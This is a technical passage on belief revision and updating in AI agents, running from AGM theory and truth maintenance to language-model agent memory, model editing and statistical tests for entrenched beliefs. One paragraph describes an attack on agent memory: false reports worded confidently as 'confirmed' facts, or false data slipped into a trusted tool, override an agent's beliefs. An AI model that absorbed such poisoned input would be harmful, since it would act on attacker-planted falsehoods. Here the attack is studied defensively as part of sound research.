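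Suppose the agent believes B because the log lists the job as finished and the agent doesn't believe that the log entry belongs to another server. Because it believes B, it also believes that the old disk is safe to wipe. When it discovers that the entry belongs to another server, the system withdraws B. The system then follows the recorded links and withdraws the belief about the old disk, unless that belief has another justification. It doesn't allow circular support, so it can't retain the two beliefs just because they support each other.

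When the system removes B, it doesn't add not-B, so the change is what AGM theory calls contraction. Its rule for contraction is to give up a belief when the belief's last justification fails. It restores a belief only if one of that belief's own justifications is satisfied again, so it doesn't restore beliefs in the way AGM's recovery postulate requires.

If the agent's beliefs contradict one another, the system traces the contradiction to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them. Reasons alone don't determine which one to withdraw, so Doyle's 1991 paper proposes choosing by preferences, such as trusting newer logs or favouring one tool over another. These preferences may be incomplete and may conflict, so several revisions can be equally good. Doyle proves that no method of combining them satisfies every desirable condition, a result related to the impossibility theorems about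 voting.

Justifications also have no strength, so truth maintenance, like credibility-limited revision, can't accumulate weak evidence such as the three alarms. An agent that has to weigh such evidence needs numbers in addition to justifications.

### Memory for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually stores notes outside the model and retrieves some of them as needed. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that AGM theory is hard to apply to such an agent because its beliefs may be spread over its stored memory, retrieved text, summaries and the model's own parameters. For example, if the agent deletes "the backup is intact" from its notes, the claim may remain in a summary.

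*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) studies a memory called Nous that stores beliefs as probabilities. For each attribute of a thing, such as the state of last night's backup, Nous keeps a probability for every possible value. Each new report comes with a reliability r. Nous multiplies the reported value's probability by r and each other value's probability by an equal share of 1 − r, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

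If "intact" and "corrupt" are the only values, a report of corruption from a source with reliability r multiplies the odds of corruption by r / (1 − r). A reliability of 0.95 gives a factor of 19. At 0.5 the report has no effect, and below 0.5 it lowers the odds. Lowering the odds is appropriate if the source usually lies, but a report from a source that guesses should have no effect.

Singh first found that this updating made no useful difference. On 385 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, a language model judged 69.6% of the answers given with Nous to be acceptable, and 72.5% when Singh replaced the update with a rule that keeps the latest value. A stricter score based on shared words was nearly the same for both. Most of the questions concerned facts that speakers had stated once or that had changed cleanly, and Nous treated every statement as equally reliable.

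Singh then had a language model estimate reliability from wording. Phrases like "I think" lowered the estimate, and "confirmed" raised it. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers about the current value of a changing attribute in 60 invented scenarios. The last column is for a language model that read every statement in order.

| Situation | Weighted by reliability | Latest value | Model reading everything |
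|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value, noisy reports | 100 | 42 | 75 |
| Conflict between reliable and unreliable reports | 100 | 25 | 83 |
| Clean change | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Confident reports false, hedged ones true | 0 | 42 | 17 |

Reliability weighting helps when reports conflict and confidently worded reports are more likely to be true. Singh built that correlation into the first four situations, so the perfect scores show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would help in real conversations. The last row gives the result when the correlation is reversed.

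An attacker can exploit the same weakness by writing confidently. False statements that Singh worded as confirmed facts received a mean reliability of 0.96. The remedy was to cap each report's reliability at a level set by its channel. In a simulation with four trusted reports and 50 false ones from a channel with a trust level of 0.2, the false reports never changed the belief, but they always did when Nous relied on wording alone. The cap works for channels with trust up to 0.5, where reports can't push a two-valued belief towards what they state. It fails above about 0.55.

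The cap also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent them through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The protection fails completely if an attacker gets false data into a tool the agent trusts, unless the agent traces the data back to its origin. Singh describes this tracing as a requirement but didn't build it.

Nous keeps a separate distribution for each attribute, so it can't represent the dependence between B and S that a corruption report creates. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on dependencies instead. In its example, an agent has noted that a user is free on Friday afternoon, concluded that a 3 p.m. review is feasible, and prepared to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. An agent that corrects only the contradicted note would still book the review.

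StateGraph is a form of truth maintenance in which a language model has to find the justifications. It proposes links between notes and checks whether the second note in each link would still hold if the first were no longer valid. It then labels the link strict, weak or absent. When a note is no longer valid, StateGraph withdraws the notes that strictly depended on it and have no other support, marks weakly dependent notes as uncertain, and sends affected actions back for replanning.

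Wang and colleagues tested this on 50 cases, scoring how well each system identified the notes that needed revision. StateGraph beat their reimplementation of a rival system, CUPMem, by 6.9 points when a consequence was one step away and by 26.0 points at three or more steps. It used about 12,500 tokens per case, compared with 90,600 for CUPMem and 3,500 for simple retrieval. The widening gap in scores fits the idea that tracking dependencies helps, but the test was small and StateGraph's designers wrote the cases themselves. If StateGraph missed a link, the agent would act on a note that had lost its support.

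Other designs apply AGM-style revision to a memory that keeps old versions of its entries. If such a design provably satisfies the basic postulates, the memory always accepts a new entry (the success postulate), a consistent entry leaves the memory consistent, and logically equivalent entries give the same result. These guarantees about the memory are useful, but they don't ensure that a language model extracted the entry correctly or will use the revised version when it answers. The success postulate can even be harmful, since it requires the memory to accept a false entry from an attacker.

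### Editing the model itself

Unlike changing stored notes, model editing changes the model's parameters so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. Its developers often describe the aim as belief revision, because they want the model's other answers to remain consistent with the new one. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) presents twelve objections in three groups.

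The first group is about what the right result would be. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it isn't clear whether it should conclude that both are American, both Canadian or both something else. The answer depends on the model's background beliefs, which editors rarely check. An edit also typically arrives as a sentence without a source, so nothing indicates whether the model should accept or resist it. And an agent with other things to do shouldn't use unlimited computation to keep its beliefs coherent.

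The second group concerns testing. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Many test sentences are too vague to be simply true or false. Most tests also replace a true answer with a false one, even though the practical purpose is to correct mistakes.

The last group concerns whether a language model has beliefs to edit. It may simulate many speakers with different views, or act as a store of text with no aim of being consistent. Training to predict the next word on fixed data gives it no obvious practice in revising beliefs. It can also express uncertainty in two ways, by giving an answer a probability of 80% or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit to one may leave the other unchanged.

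Hase and colleagues also partly address the problem of testing. They generated 204 million tokens of text about an artificial world in which, for example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. They trained a small language model of 83 million parameters on the text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. They used the Bayesian model to calculate exactly how much each edit should change other beliefs.

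The edited language model almost always gave the requested new answer. But when an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model answered that question correctly only 1% of the time. For instance, changing the model's answer about where someone had studied did not change the occupation it predicted for them. Hase and colleagues used one editing method and one small model, and they acknowledge that a larger model might do better. The result still shows that an edit can produce the requested answer without revising the beliefs that depend on it.

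External memory avoids some of the other objections. It can record a source and a strength for each report, and a designer can inspect the rule that revises the memory. The maintenance agent's belief about last night's backup should be stored there because it changes daily. But the language model still interprets the notes using whatever its parameters contain, so the objections about background beliefs and the model's consistency remain.

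### Choosing with probabilities and with ranks

The agent's beliefs matter because it may wipe a disk. Expected utility theory weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose wiping the old disk gains g if the backup is intact and loses l if it is corrupt, compared with leaving the disk alone. The agent should wipe it only if

P(B) × g > P(not-B) × l, or equivalently, odds on B > l / g

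If losing the data is 50 times as bad as freeing the disk is good, the agent should free the disk at its starting odds of 99 to 1, but not after one alarm lowers them to 9.9 to 1. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, it should leave the disk alone even before any alarm. The odds needed to act safely on B depend on the stakes, so no fixed threshold for belief works for every action.

Giang and Shenoy (2000), in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs*, developed a counterpart for ranks. They value an outcome by finding an equally good gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes. The gamble is a pair (x, y), where x is the rank of getting the best outcome, y is the rank of getting the worst, and at least one of them is 0. Higher values of y − x are better. An action with several outcomes has the utility

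U = min (δᵢ + Uᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the rank of outcome i and Uᵢ is its pair. The agent adds δᵢ to both numbers in each outcome's pair, then takes the lowest first number and the lowest second number across all outcomes. Giang and Shenoy prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy six axioms, modelled on those for expected utility, must choose as if it used this formula.

For the maintenance agent, the best outcome is a free disk with the data safe, (0, ∞), and the worst is lost data, (∞, 0). When the agent believes B with firmness 2, corruption has rank 2, so wiping the disk has utility min{(0, ∞), (∞, 2)} = (0, 2). If the agent values leaving the disk alone at (0, 1), it prefers to wipe the disk at the start, is indifferent after one alarm, when wiping is worth (0, 1), and prefers to leave the disk alone after two. The second number in the utility of leaving the disk alone determines how firmly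 the agent must believe B before it wipes the disk, just as l / g determines the odds it needs.

Giang and Shenoy give the example of a homeowner in an earthquake zone. Reliable probabilities for earthquakes are hard to get, and planning for the worst case would mean building for total destruction. With the ranks and utilities they assume, the homeowner's prospects fall between an earthquake of intensity 3 and one of intensity 4, so the house should withstand intensity 4. The theory is attractive in such cases because it requires only rough judgments.

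The rule is too coarse when differences are small or risks add up. If the agent believes that a disk will be free tonight and gives a delay until tomorrow a high enough rank, it may value this exactly as much as a guarantee of having the disk tonight. Worse, ranks don't add up small risks, as in the example of the machine with 1,000 parts. If the worst outcome is losing any data, the rule gives wiping 100 disks the same utility as wiping one, even when each disk's backup has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt.

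### Keeping or dropping a plan

Recalculating every choice at every step takes time, so agents commit to plans. In 1991 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three kinds of commitment:

- Under blind commitment, an agent keeps its plan until it believes that it has achieved the intended result.
- Under single-minded commitment, it also drops the plan if it stops believing that the result is achievable.
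- Under open-minded commitment, it keeps the plan only as long as the result is still one of its goals.

Whether an agent drops a plan can depend on how the designer describes the intended result. Suppose the result is "the old disk is wiped". Learning that the backup is corrupt doesn't make this impossible, so even a single-minded agent would carry on and destroy the only good copy. If the result is "the old disk is wiped and a good copy remains", and no other good copy exists, the agent drops the plan as soon as it stops believing B, which with ranks happens at the second alarm.

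Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Yoav Shoham proposed a joint theory of revising beliefs and intentions in 2010. In their model, an intention is an action paired with a time, such as wiping the disk at 3 a.m. Each action has preconditions, and the agent must consider it possible that the preconditions of all its intended actions hold together. When the agent receives new information, it first revises its beliefs under AGM-style postulates, then gives up some intentions if they no longer fit those beliefs. A new intention can displace older ones, but it gives the agent no new evidence about the state of the backup.

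Intentions support beliefs about the future. An agent that intends to wipe the disk at 3 a.m. can schedule another job assuming there will be free space at 4 a.m. If it cancels the wipe, it should drop that assumption too. The agent therefore needs to treat beliefs based on plans separately from beliefs based on evidence, or it could mistake its own schedule for proof that the disk is free.

The requirement that the preconditions be possible is weak. If B is a precondition for wiping the disk, the agent may keep its intention after the second alarm, when it has no opinion about B, and must drop the intention only after the third, when it believes not-B. This is reasonable for plans that do little harm if they fail. For an action that can destroy data, the designer should require the agent to believe the precondition, and to believe it more firmly when more is at stake.

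How often an agent should reconsider its plans is partly an empirical question. David Kinny and Georgeff studied it in 1991 with Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. They compared "bold" agents, which finished each plan before making another, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered after every step. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's score as a share of the points available.

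When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones wasted time replanning. When it changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed sooner that a target had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Longer planning times favoured bold agents. Bold agents also improved if certain events, such as the disappearance of the target, made them reconsider early.

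A simple calculation shows why the best interval depends on both factors. Suppose each step of a plan takes a minute, reconsidering takes r minutes, and in any minute there is a small probability q that a change makes the plan pointless. An agent that reconsiders every k steps spends r / k minutes per step on reconsidering. A change comes on average halfway through an interval, so the agent also wastes about q × k / 2 minutes per step on doomed work. The total is lowest when

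k = √(2r / q)

If reconsidering takes half a minute and q is 0.01, the agent should reconsider every ten steps. If the world changes four times as fast, it should reconsider every five steps.

This calculation assumes that a mistake wastes only time, as it does in Tileworld. Wiping a disk is irreversible, so the maintenance agent should also reconsider after any alarm that could lower its odds on B below l / g, and immediately before the wipe, even if it has just reconsidered.

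## Tests for unwarranted rigidity

Reconsidering a plan just before wiping a disk does no good if the agent's beliefs have stopped responding to evidence. But a belief that barely moves may have strong support. Suppose one maintenance agent has odds of a million to one in favor of the backup being intact, based on many good checks. Two independent alarms, each ten times as likely if the backup is corrupt, cut the odds to 10,000 to 1, so its credence falls from 0.999999 to 0.9999. Another agent starts at the same credence and ignores both alarms. Rounded to two decimal places, both agents' credences stay at 1.00, so stability alone doesn't reveal that only the second agent is at fault.

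### Inspecting the stored state

The quickest test is to search the agent's stored state for contingent claims with probability 0 or 1, or with infinite firmness. Neither conditionalization nor the ranking rule A→n can change these values. The main case where this is usually harmless is certainty that a line is present in the log.

The search should include the probabilities the agent uses to interpret evidence. For example, an agent may have credence 0.8 that a backup is intact, but assign probability 0 to a corrupt backup passing a test restore. Its credence looks normal until the first restore succeeds, which makes the agent permanently certain that the backup is intact. The search should also cover any list of protected beliefs.

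Rounding can also create certainty. Computers usually store probabilities in a format with no values between 1 and about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. If an agent starts at odds of 99 to 1 on B and receives fifteen good reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, its credence in not-B should be about 10⁻¹⁷. An agent that stores only its credence in B will round that credence to exactly 1, and no later alarm can lower it. Storing the logarithm of the odds avoids this.

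Inspection doesn't show how the agent responds to evidence. The agent that ignored both alarms had a credence of 0.999999, which passes inspection. An agent built on a language model may have no table of probabilities to inspect.

### The martingale property

A record of an agent's credences can expose some faults even if the observer doesn't know what evidence the agent received. This is possible because of the martingale property: before evidence arrives, the expected value of a Bayesian agent's later credence equals its present credence. (A Bayesian agent is one that obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes.) For evidence that either arrives (R) or doesn't (not-R), the property is

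P(R) × P(B | R) + P(not-R) × P(B | not-R) = P(B)

The two products are the probabilities of "B and R" and "B and not-R", which add up to P(B).

Suppose 80% of the backups on a group of old servers are intact, and the agent has a credence of 0.8 that any given backup is intact. A quick check gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the backup is intact or corrupt. A good result raises the agent's credence to 0.941, and a bad one lowers it to 0.5. The agent expects a good result with probability 0.68, so its expected later credence is 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5, or 0.8, the same as its current credence. The agent knows that its credence will change, but it can't expect an increase on average, because if it did, it should have raised its credence already.

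Ranks don't have the martingale property. If an agent believes B, only a report that it disbelieved in advance can make that belief less firm. Any other report leaves the belief as firm as before or makes it firmer. A long record of steady or rising firmness is therefore normal for an agent that uses ranks, and the tests based on the martingale property apply only to probabilities.

### The Martingale Score

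*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) used the martingale property to check how language models continue sequences of data. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to measure belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update towards what one already leans to, whatever the evidence. They collect many pairs of credences, one from before a step of reasoning and one from after it, and fit a straight line:

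change in credence = M × prior credence + constant + error

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, is the covariance of the change and the prior credence divided by the variance of the prior credence. If the martingale property holds, the average change is 0 at every prior credence, so the covariance is 0 and M approaches 0 as the sample grows. A positive score means higher prior credences tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones.

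He and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from three domains:

- forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket
- contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView
- decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews

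Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. It had no system prompt, a prompt to consider that it might be wrong, or a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and assigned a probability to the answer at each step.

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings (six models, three domains and three prompts), and 48 of the positive scores were statistically significant at the 5% level. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. Each score is the slope for a single reasoning step. If the slope stayed at 0.037, two forecasts that start 0.40 apart would be about 0.58 apart after ten steps. With debate, 12 of the 18 forecasting scores were negative, none of them significantly, while all 18 paper-review scores were positive.

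In forecasting, Martingale Scores further from 0 went with larger errors. He et al. measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Answering 0.5 to everything gives a Brier score of 0.25. On their fitted line for chain-of-thought forecasting, the Brier score is slightly better than this at a Martingale Score of 0 and worse at 0.04. The association remained after they controlled for domain, reasoning method, model and prompt. They conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy, but they compared whole settings rather than varying entrenchment alone, so something else about a setting could have caused both the entrenchment and the errors. They concede that the paper-review results don't establish the link.

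The study may have measured the judge's beliefs rather than those of the models being tested. The judge's ratings correlated well with those of three other models (0.75 to 0.78) and two human evaluators (0.88 and 0.72). But the judge was instructed to give its own probability, as an independent observer, after reading each step. The ratings therefore measure how far the written reasoning would persuade a reader. A model that had settled on its answer before writing, and then gave its reasons one at a time, could get a positive score without changing its mind. The models also received no outside evidence between steps, so the study tests whether reasoning reinforces a leaning, not whether a model resists contrary evidence.

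### What the score can get wrong

With only two prior credences, M is the difference between the two changes divided by the difference between the priors, so the score is easy to try on invented cases.

| Case | Credences before | Credences after | M | Is the agent at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leanings harden without evidence | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Sound evidence corrects underconfidence | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.0 | No |
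| The agent ignores its evidence | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | Yes |
| Every credence rises without evidence | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| Leanings on the same side harden without evidence | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.97 | −0.93 | Yes |

In the underconfidence case, suppose the maintenance agent gives credence 0.3 to each backup being intact in one group of servers and 0.7 in another. It then finds reliable records showing that 10% of the first group's backups are intact and 90% of the second's. The agent is right to move its credences to 0.1 and 0.9, yet it scores twice as high as the agent whose credences became more extreme for no reason.

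Outcomes can distinguish these two cases. The correction lowers the agent's expected Brier score from 0.13 to 0.09. If the original credences of 0.3 and 0.7 had matched the real frequencies, hardening them to 0.2 and 0.8 would have raised the expected score from 0.21 to 0.22. A positive Martingale Score is therefore stronger evidence of a fault when higher scores go with larger errors, as He and colleagues found in forecasting. On r/ChangeMyView, there are no outcomes to check the score against.

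The martingale property concerns what the agent expects, while an observer sees what actually happens. The two agree on average only if the agent has a correct model of its evidence. Suppose an agent with credence 0.5 expects a good or a bad report with equal probability, and would move to 0.8 or 0.2 respectively. If its tool can only produce good reports and the agent doesn't know this, its credence will rise every time, even though it conditionalizes perfectly. In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) doubts for this kind of reason that one can test for Bayesian updating in many environments. Many rules that look non-Bayesian produce the same observations as Bayesian updating from a false model.

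An agent that never changes its credences scores 0, the ideal result, while a less rigid agent can score worse. In the earlier example of the old servers, the credences of 0.8 and 0.2 match the real frequencies, and the quick check has a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose the agent treats that ratio as 2. From 0.8 it moves to 0.889 or 0.667, depending on the check's result, for an average of 0.818. From 0.2 it moves to an average of 0.182. Its score is about 0.06.

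The slope alone can't reliably detect the faults in the last two rows of the table. An equal rise in every credence affects only the constant, so an observer should also check the average change. If all the leanings are on the same side of 0.5, the weaker ones have more room to harden, and the slope turns negative. This might explain why the three negative chain-of-thought scores in the study by He and colleagues all came from paper review with the one-sided prompt, even though that prompt was supposed to increase entrenchment.

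Errors in reading credences push the score down too. If a reading is too high by accident, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like a fall from a high credence. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, calculate that a perfectly rational agent will then score

−σ² / (V + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the reading errors and V is the variance of the true credences. Their correction uses the reading from one step earlier, whose error doesn't enter the change. It divides the covariance of the change with that earlier reading by the covariance of the current and earlier readings. For a simulated rational agent, the uncorrected score was −0.035 and the corrected one 0.002. With the correction, they found that language models choosing laboratory experiments overreacted to data instead of becoming entrenched.

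Independent reading errors therefore can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may have hidden part of the effect. But their judge rated all the steps of a chain in one pass, so its errors may not have been independent.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the martingale property to derive another test. It measures an agent's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's credence. This is highest at 0.5 and falls to 0 at certainty. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence. For a Bayesian agent, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. So on average, an agent whose credence moves a lot should also become much more certain, and vice versa.

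The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence moves from p to p′, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

The expected value of p′ is p by the martingale property, so the expected value of the right-hand side is 0. A positive average means credences tend to drift towards 0.5, and a negative average means they tend to drift away from it.

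The next table applies the test to the quick check on an old server, starting from a credence of 0.8.

| How the agent treats the likelihood ratio of 4 | After a good result | After a bad result | Expected movement | Expected uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As 4 (correct) | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| As 2 (underreaction) | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| As 16 (overreaction) | 0.985 | 0.200 | 0.138 | 0.098 |
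| As 1 (no reaction) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |

The beliefs of the agent that underreacts move about half as much as its gain in certainty requires. The agent that doesn't react at all passes the test, because its record matches that of a Bayesian agent that received no information. Augenblick and Rabin consider this acceptable, since a rational person can miss a signal, but it is a serious gap for a designer who knows that the alarms reached the agent.

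Like the Martingale Score, the test can also fail an agent that updates soundly. The agent that soundly corrected its credence from 0.7 to 0.9 fails because its movement was only 0.04 while its uncertainty fell by 0.12. The test also can't detect any fault in an update that starts from exactly 0.5, where 2p − 1 is 0. Independent reading errors add movement, so they can make a rigid agent look normal.

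Rigidity is harder to detect this way than overreaction. If an agent starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth, total movement above 5 has at most a 5% chance of occurring under Bayesian updating, so one such record is enough to reject Bayesian updating at the 5% level. But no single record can establish that an agent moved too little. Suppose a disk has a 50% chance of lasting 100 hours without an error, with the same small risk in each hour. If the disk survives, a Bayesian agent's credence that it will last the full 100 hours rises slightly every hour, from 0.5 to 1. The agent's uncertainty falls by 0.25, but its total movement is only about 0.003. When disks fail, credence drops suddenly, and these larger movements raise the average across all disks to match the average fall in uncertainty.

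Augenblick and Rabin therefore combine many records, and suggest using their main test only when total movement is at least 3. The agent that treats the likelihood ratio as 2 would need about 270 checks to reach that total. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that these people's beliefs moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. The predictions of an algorithm that forecast baseball games moved slightly too little.

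### Response to evidence of known strength

An experimenter who controls the evidence can compare the agent's response with the correct one. The natural scale is the logarithm of the odds, because a Bayesian agent adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to it whatever its starting credence. The test is to calculate

response ratio = (log of new odds − log of old odds) / log of likelihood ratio

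A response ratio of 1 means the agent revised its credence by the correct amount, a ratio below 1 means it revised too little, and a ratio of 0 means it did not revise at all. For example, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 10 against B should lower a credence of 0.99 in B to 0.908. If the agent lowers it only to 0.97, the response ratio is 0.49.

One measurement doesn't identify the cause of a low ratio. Augenblick and Rabin use a model of biased updating with two weights, which in logarithms is

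log of new odds = α × log of old odds + β × log of likelihood ratio

A Bayesian agent has α = 1 and β = 1. If β is below 1, the agent gives all evidence too little weight. If α is above 1, it exaggerates whatever it already believes. Suppose α is 1.25, β is 1, and the agent's credence in B is 0.8. Its response ratio is 0.75 after a bad result on the quick check and 1.25 after a good one. From a credence of 0.5, both ratios are 1, because the logarithm of even odds is 0, so α has no effect. The experimenter should therefore use several starting credences and evidence both for and against B.

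Tests should also vary the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone with this pattern may respond correctly to signals of some intermediate strength, so a test that used only that strength would miss both errors.

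A low response ratio can be justified if the agent doubts the source. Suppose a working monitor raises an alarm for 50% of corrupt backups and 5% of intact ones, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the monitor is broken and raises an alarm for 20% of backups, whether or not they are corrupt. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 0.35 / 0.125, or 2.8 instead of 10, and the agent should have a response ratio of 0.45.

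The experimenter can allow for this by asking the agent beforehand how probable an alarm is if the backup is corrupt and if it is intact. Comparing the agent's response to an alarm with these answers tests whether it updates correctly. The experimenter can also compare the answers with the monitor's real record to test whether the agent has a reasonable view of the source. Both comparisons are necessary because an agent could pass the first by dismissing every source that might contradict it.

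The test is unreliable near certainty because reading a credence as 0.995 instead of 0.99 roughly doubles the odds. At a credence of 0 or 1, the log odds are infinite and the ratio is undefined, although the observer will still see that the credence doesn't move.

### Equal evidence for and against

If two independent quick checks give one good and one bad result, the likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel, and the agent's credence in B should end where it started. Suppose the agent treats the bad result as only half as strong on the logarithmic scale, so it divides the odds by 2 instead of 4. Its odds on B go from 4 to 2 and then to 8, and its credence rises from 0.8 to 0.889 even though the evidence favours neither side. After five such pairs, its credence is 0.992.

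The order of results matters if the agent exaggerates what it already believes. With α at 1.25, a bad result followed by a good one raises the agent's belief from 0.8 to 0.86, while the opposite order raises it to 0.93. Experimenters should therefore test both orders.

This test doesn't require the agent and the experimenter to agree on the strength of the evidence. If the agent suspects that the checks are less reliable than claimed, and has no reason to suspect one kind of result more than the other, its doubt weakens both equally and the results still cancel. For the same reason, an agent that gives all evidence too little weight passes, as does one that ignores evidence.

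### Counting reports

For an agent with ranks, the experimenter can count how many independent, equally strong reports against B the agent receives before it stops believing B. The correct number is the firmness of B divided by the strength of a report, rounded up. This test requires only reports and a way to check whether the agent still believes B, whereas measuring ranks by contraction requires an agent that gives up beliefs on instruction.

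A high count isn't a fault in itself, since a firmness of 20 may be warranted for B. An experimenter who doesn't know how firm B should be can compare the counts from two trials, starting each from the same saved copy of the agent. In one trial, the agent receives only reports against B. In the other, it first receives three reports for B of the same strength, which should raise the count by exactly three. An agent with firmness 2 should need two contrary reports in the first trial and five in the second. If it gives contrary reports half their proper strength, it will need four and ten. The increase of six instead of three shows the bias, even if the experimenter doesn't know the original firmness.

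The experimenter can't use the increase to detect an agent that gives every report half its proper strength, since that agent would need four reports in the first trial and seven in the second. To detect it, the experimenter has to know how firm the belief should be, given the evidence the agent has received.

The reports must come from sources the agent has reason to consider independent, because an agent should discount repeated reports from one tool. A finite trial also can't distinguish infinite firmness from very high firmness. If an agent still believes B after 50 reports of strength 1, its firmness could be 51 or infinite, and only inspecting its state can show which.

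If the agent uses probabilities, the experimenter can count the reports needed to bring its credence below a chosen threshold. If the agent shows neither ranks nor credences, the experimenter can treat its willingness to wipe the disk as a sign of belief, as long as the stakes stay the same across trials.

### Withdrawing a source

A separate test is needed to show whether a belief still depends on the evidence that produced it. The experimenter gives the agent a report, lets it update, and then supplies evidence that the source was unreliable. Suppose a corruption report lowers the agent's credence in B from 0.99 to 0.10, and the agent then learns that the tool always reports corruption. Its credence should return to 0.99. If it stays at 0.10, the agent has kept the lower credence after losing its only reason for it.

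Other evidence may arrive in between, so the best comparison is a copy of the agent that learned of the fault before the report and received everything else in the same order. The experimenter can then calculate how much of the discredited report's effect remains:

share retained = (log odds after withdrawal − log odds of the copy) / (log odds after the report − log odds of the copy)

A share of 0 means a full return, and a share of 1 means no return. If the copy is at 0.99 and the tested agent rises from 0.10 to only 0.60, the agent has retained about 62% of the effect. For this formula, any further evidence should arrive before the experimenter takes the reading after the report, so that all three readings include it.

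The experimenter can also remove the evidence for the commitment itself. For example, an agent might believe B because of a log entry, then learn that the entry belongs to another server. If nine in ten backups on such servers are intact, the agent should lower its credence in B to about 0.9. Staying at 0.99 would show unwarranted rigidity, even though 0.9 is still high.

An agent that returns to its old credence may be tracking its sources, or it may just be going along with the latest message. To rule out the second possibility, the experimenter can discredit a source that had nothing to do with B and check that the credence in B doesn't change. The test works only if the original report changed the agent's credence, since otherwise there is no change to reverse.

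### Which test finds which fault

The table's entries hold if there are enough trials and the experimenter uses evidence in both directions for the response ratio. Except in the last row, they also require starting credences that match the real frequencies and lie on both sides of 0.5. "Sometimes" for source withdrawal means that the test works only if the belief rested on the withdrawn source. For report counting, it means that the experimenter must know the right firmness. Inspecting the state, measuring response ratios and withdrawing a source together cover every fault listed, without a false alarm for the agent that merely started out underconfident.

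| Fault | State inspection | Martingale Score | Movement and uncertainty | Response ratio | Equal evidence | Report counting | Source withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty about a contingent claim | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | sometimes |
| Ignoring all evidence | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | sometimes |
| Giving all evidence too little weight | no | yes | yes | yes | no | sometimes | no |
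| Giving contrary evidence too little weight | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hardening a leaning without evidence | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | sometimes | no |
| Keeping a conclusion after its source fails | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| No fault: sound correction of underconfidence | no | false alarm | false alarm | no | no | no | no |

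## What has been measured in language models

An experimenter needs the agent's credences to calculate a response ratio, but a language model doesn't store them in a table. Researchers therefore have to decide what to count as a model's belief, and that decision limits what they can conclude from their results.

### What counts as a model's belief

The simplest way to measure a model's beliefs is to ask it. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities it gives when asked. It compares the probability the model gives after seeing some evidence with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's earlier answers. This comparison shows whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, but consistent answers can all be wrong.

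A model's answers may also be coherent only within a single conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct for the probabilities of related events, such as a film getting a rating of at least 95%. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the answers were usually open to a Dutch book. When all the questions were asked in one conversation, this was true in 10% of cases for Gemini and one out of 30 for Gemma. A credence stated in one conversation is therefore poor evidence of what the model will state in another.

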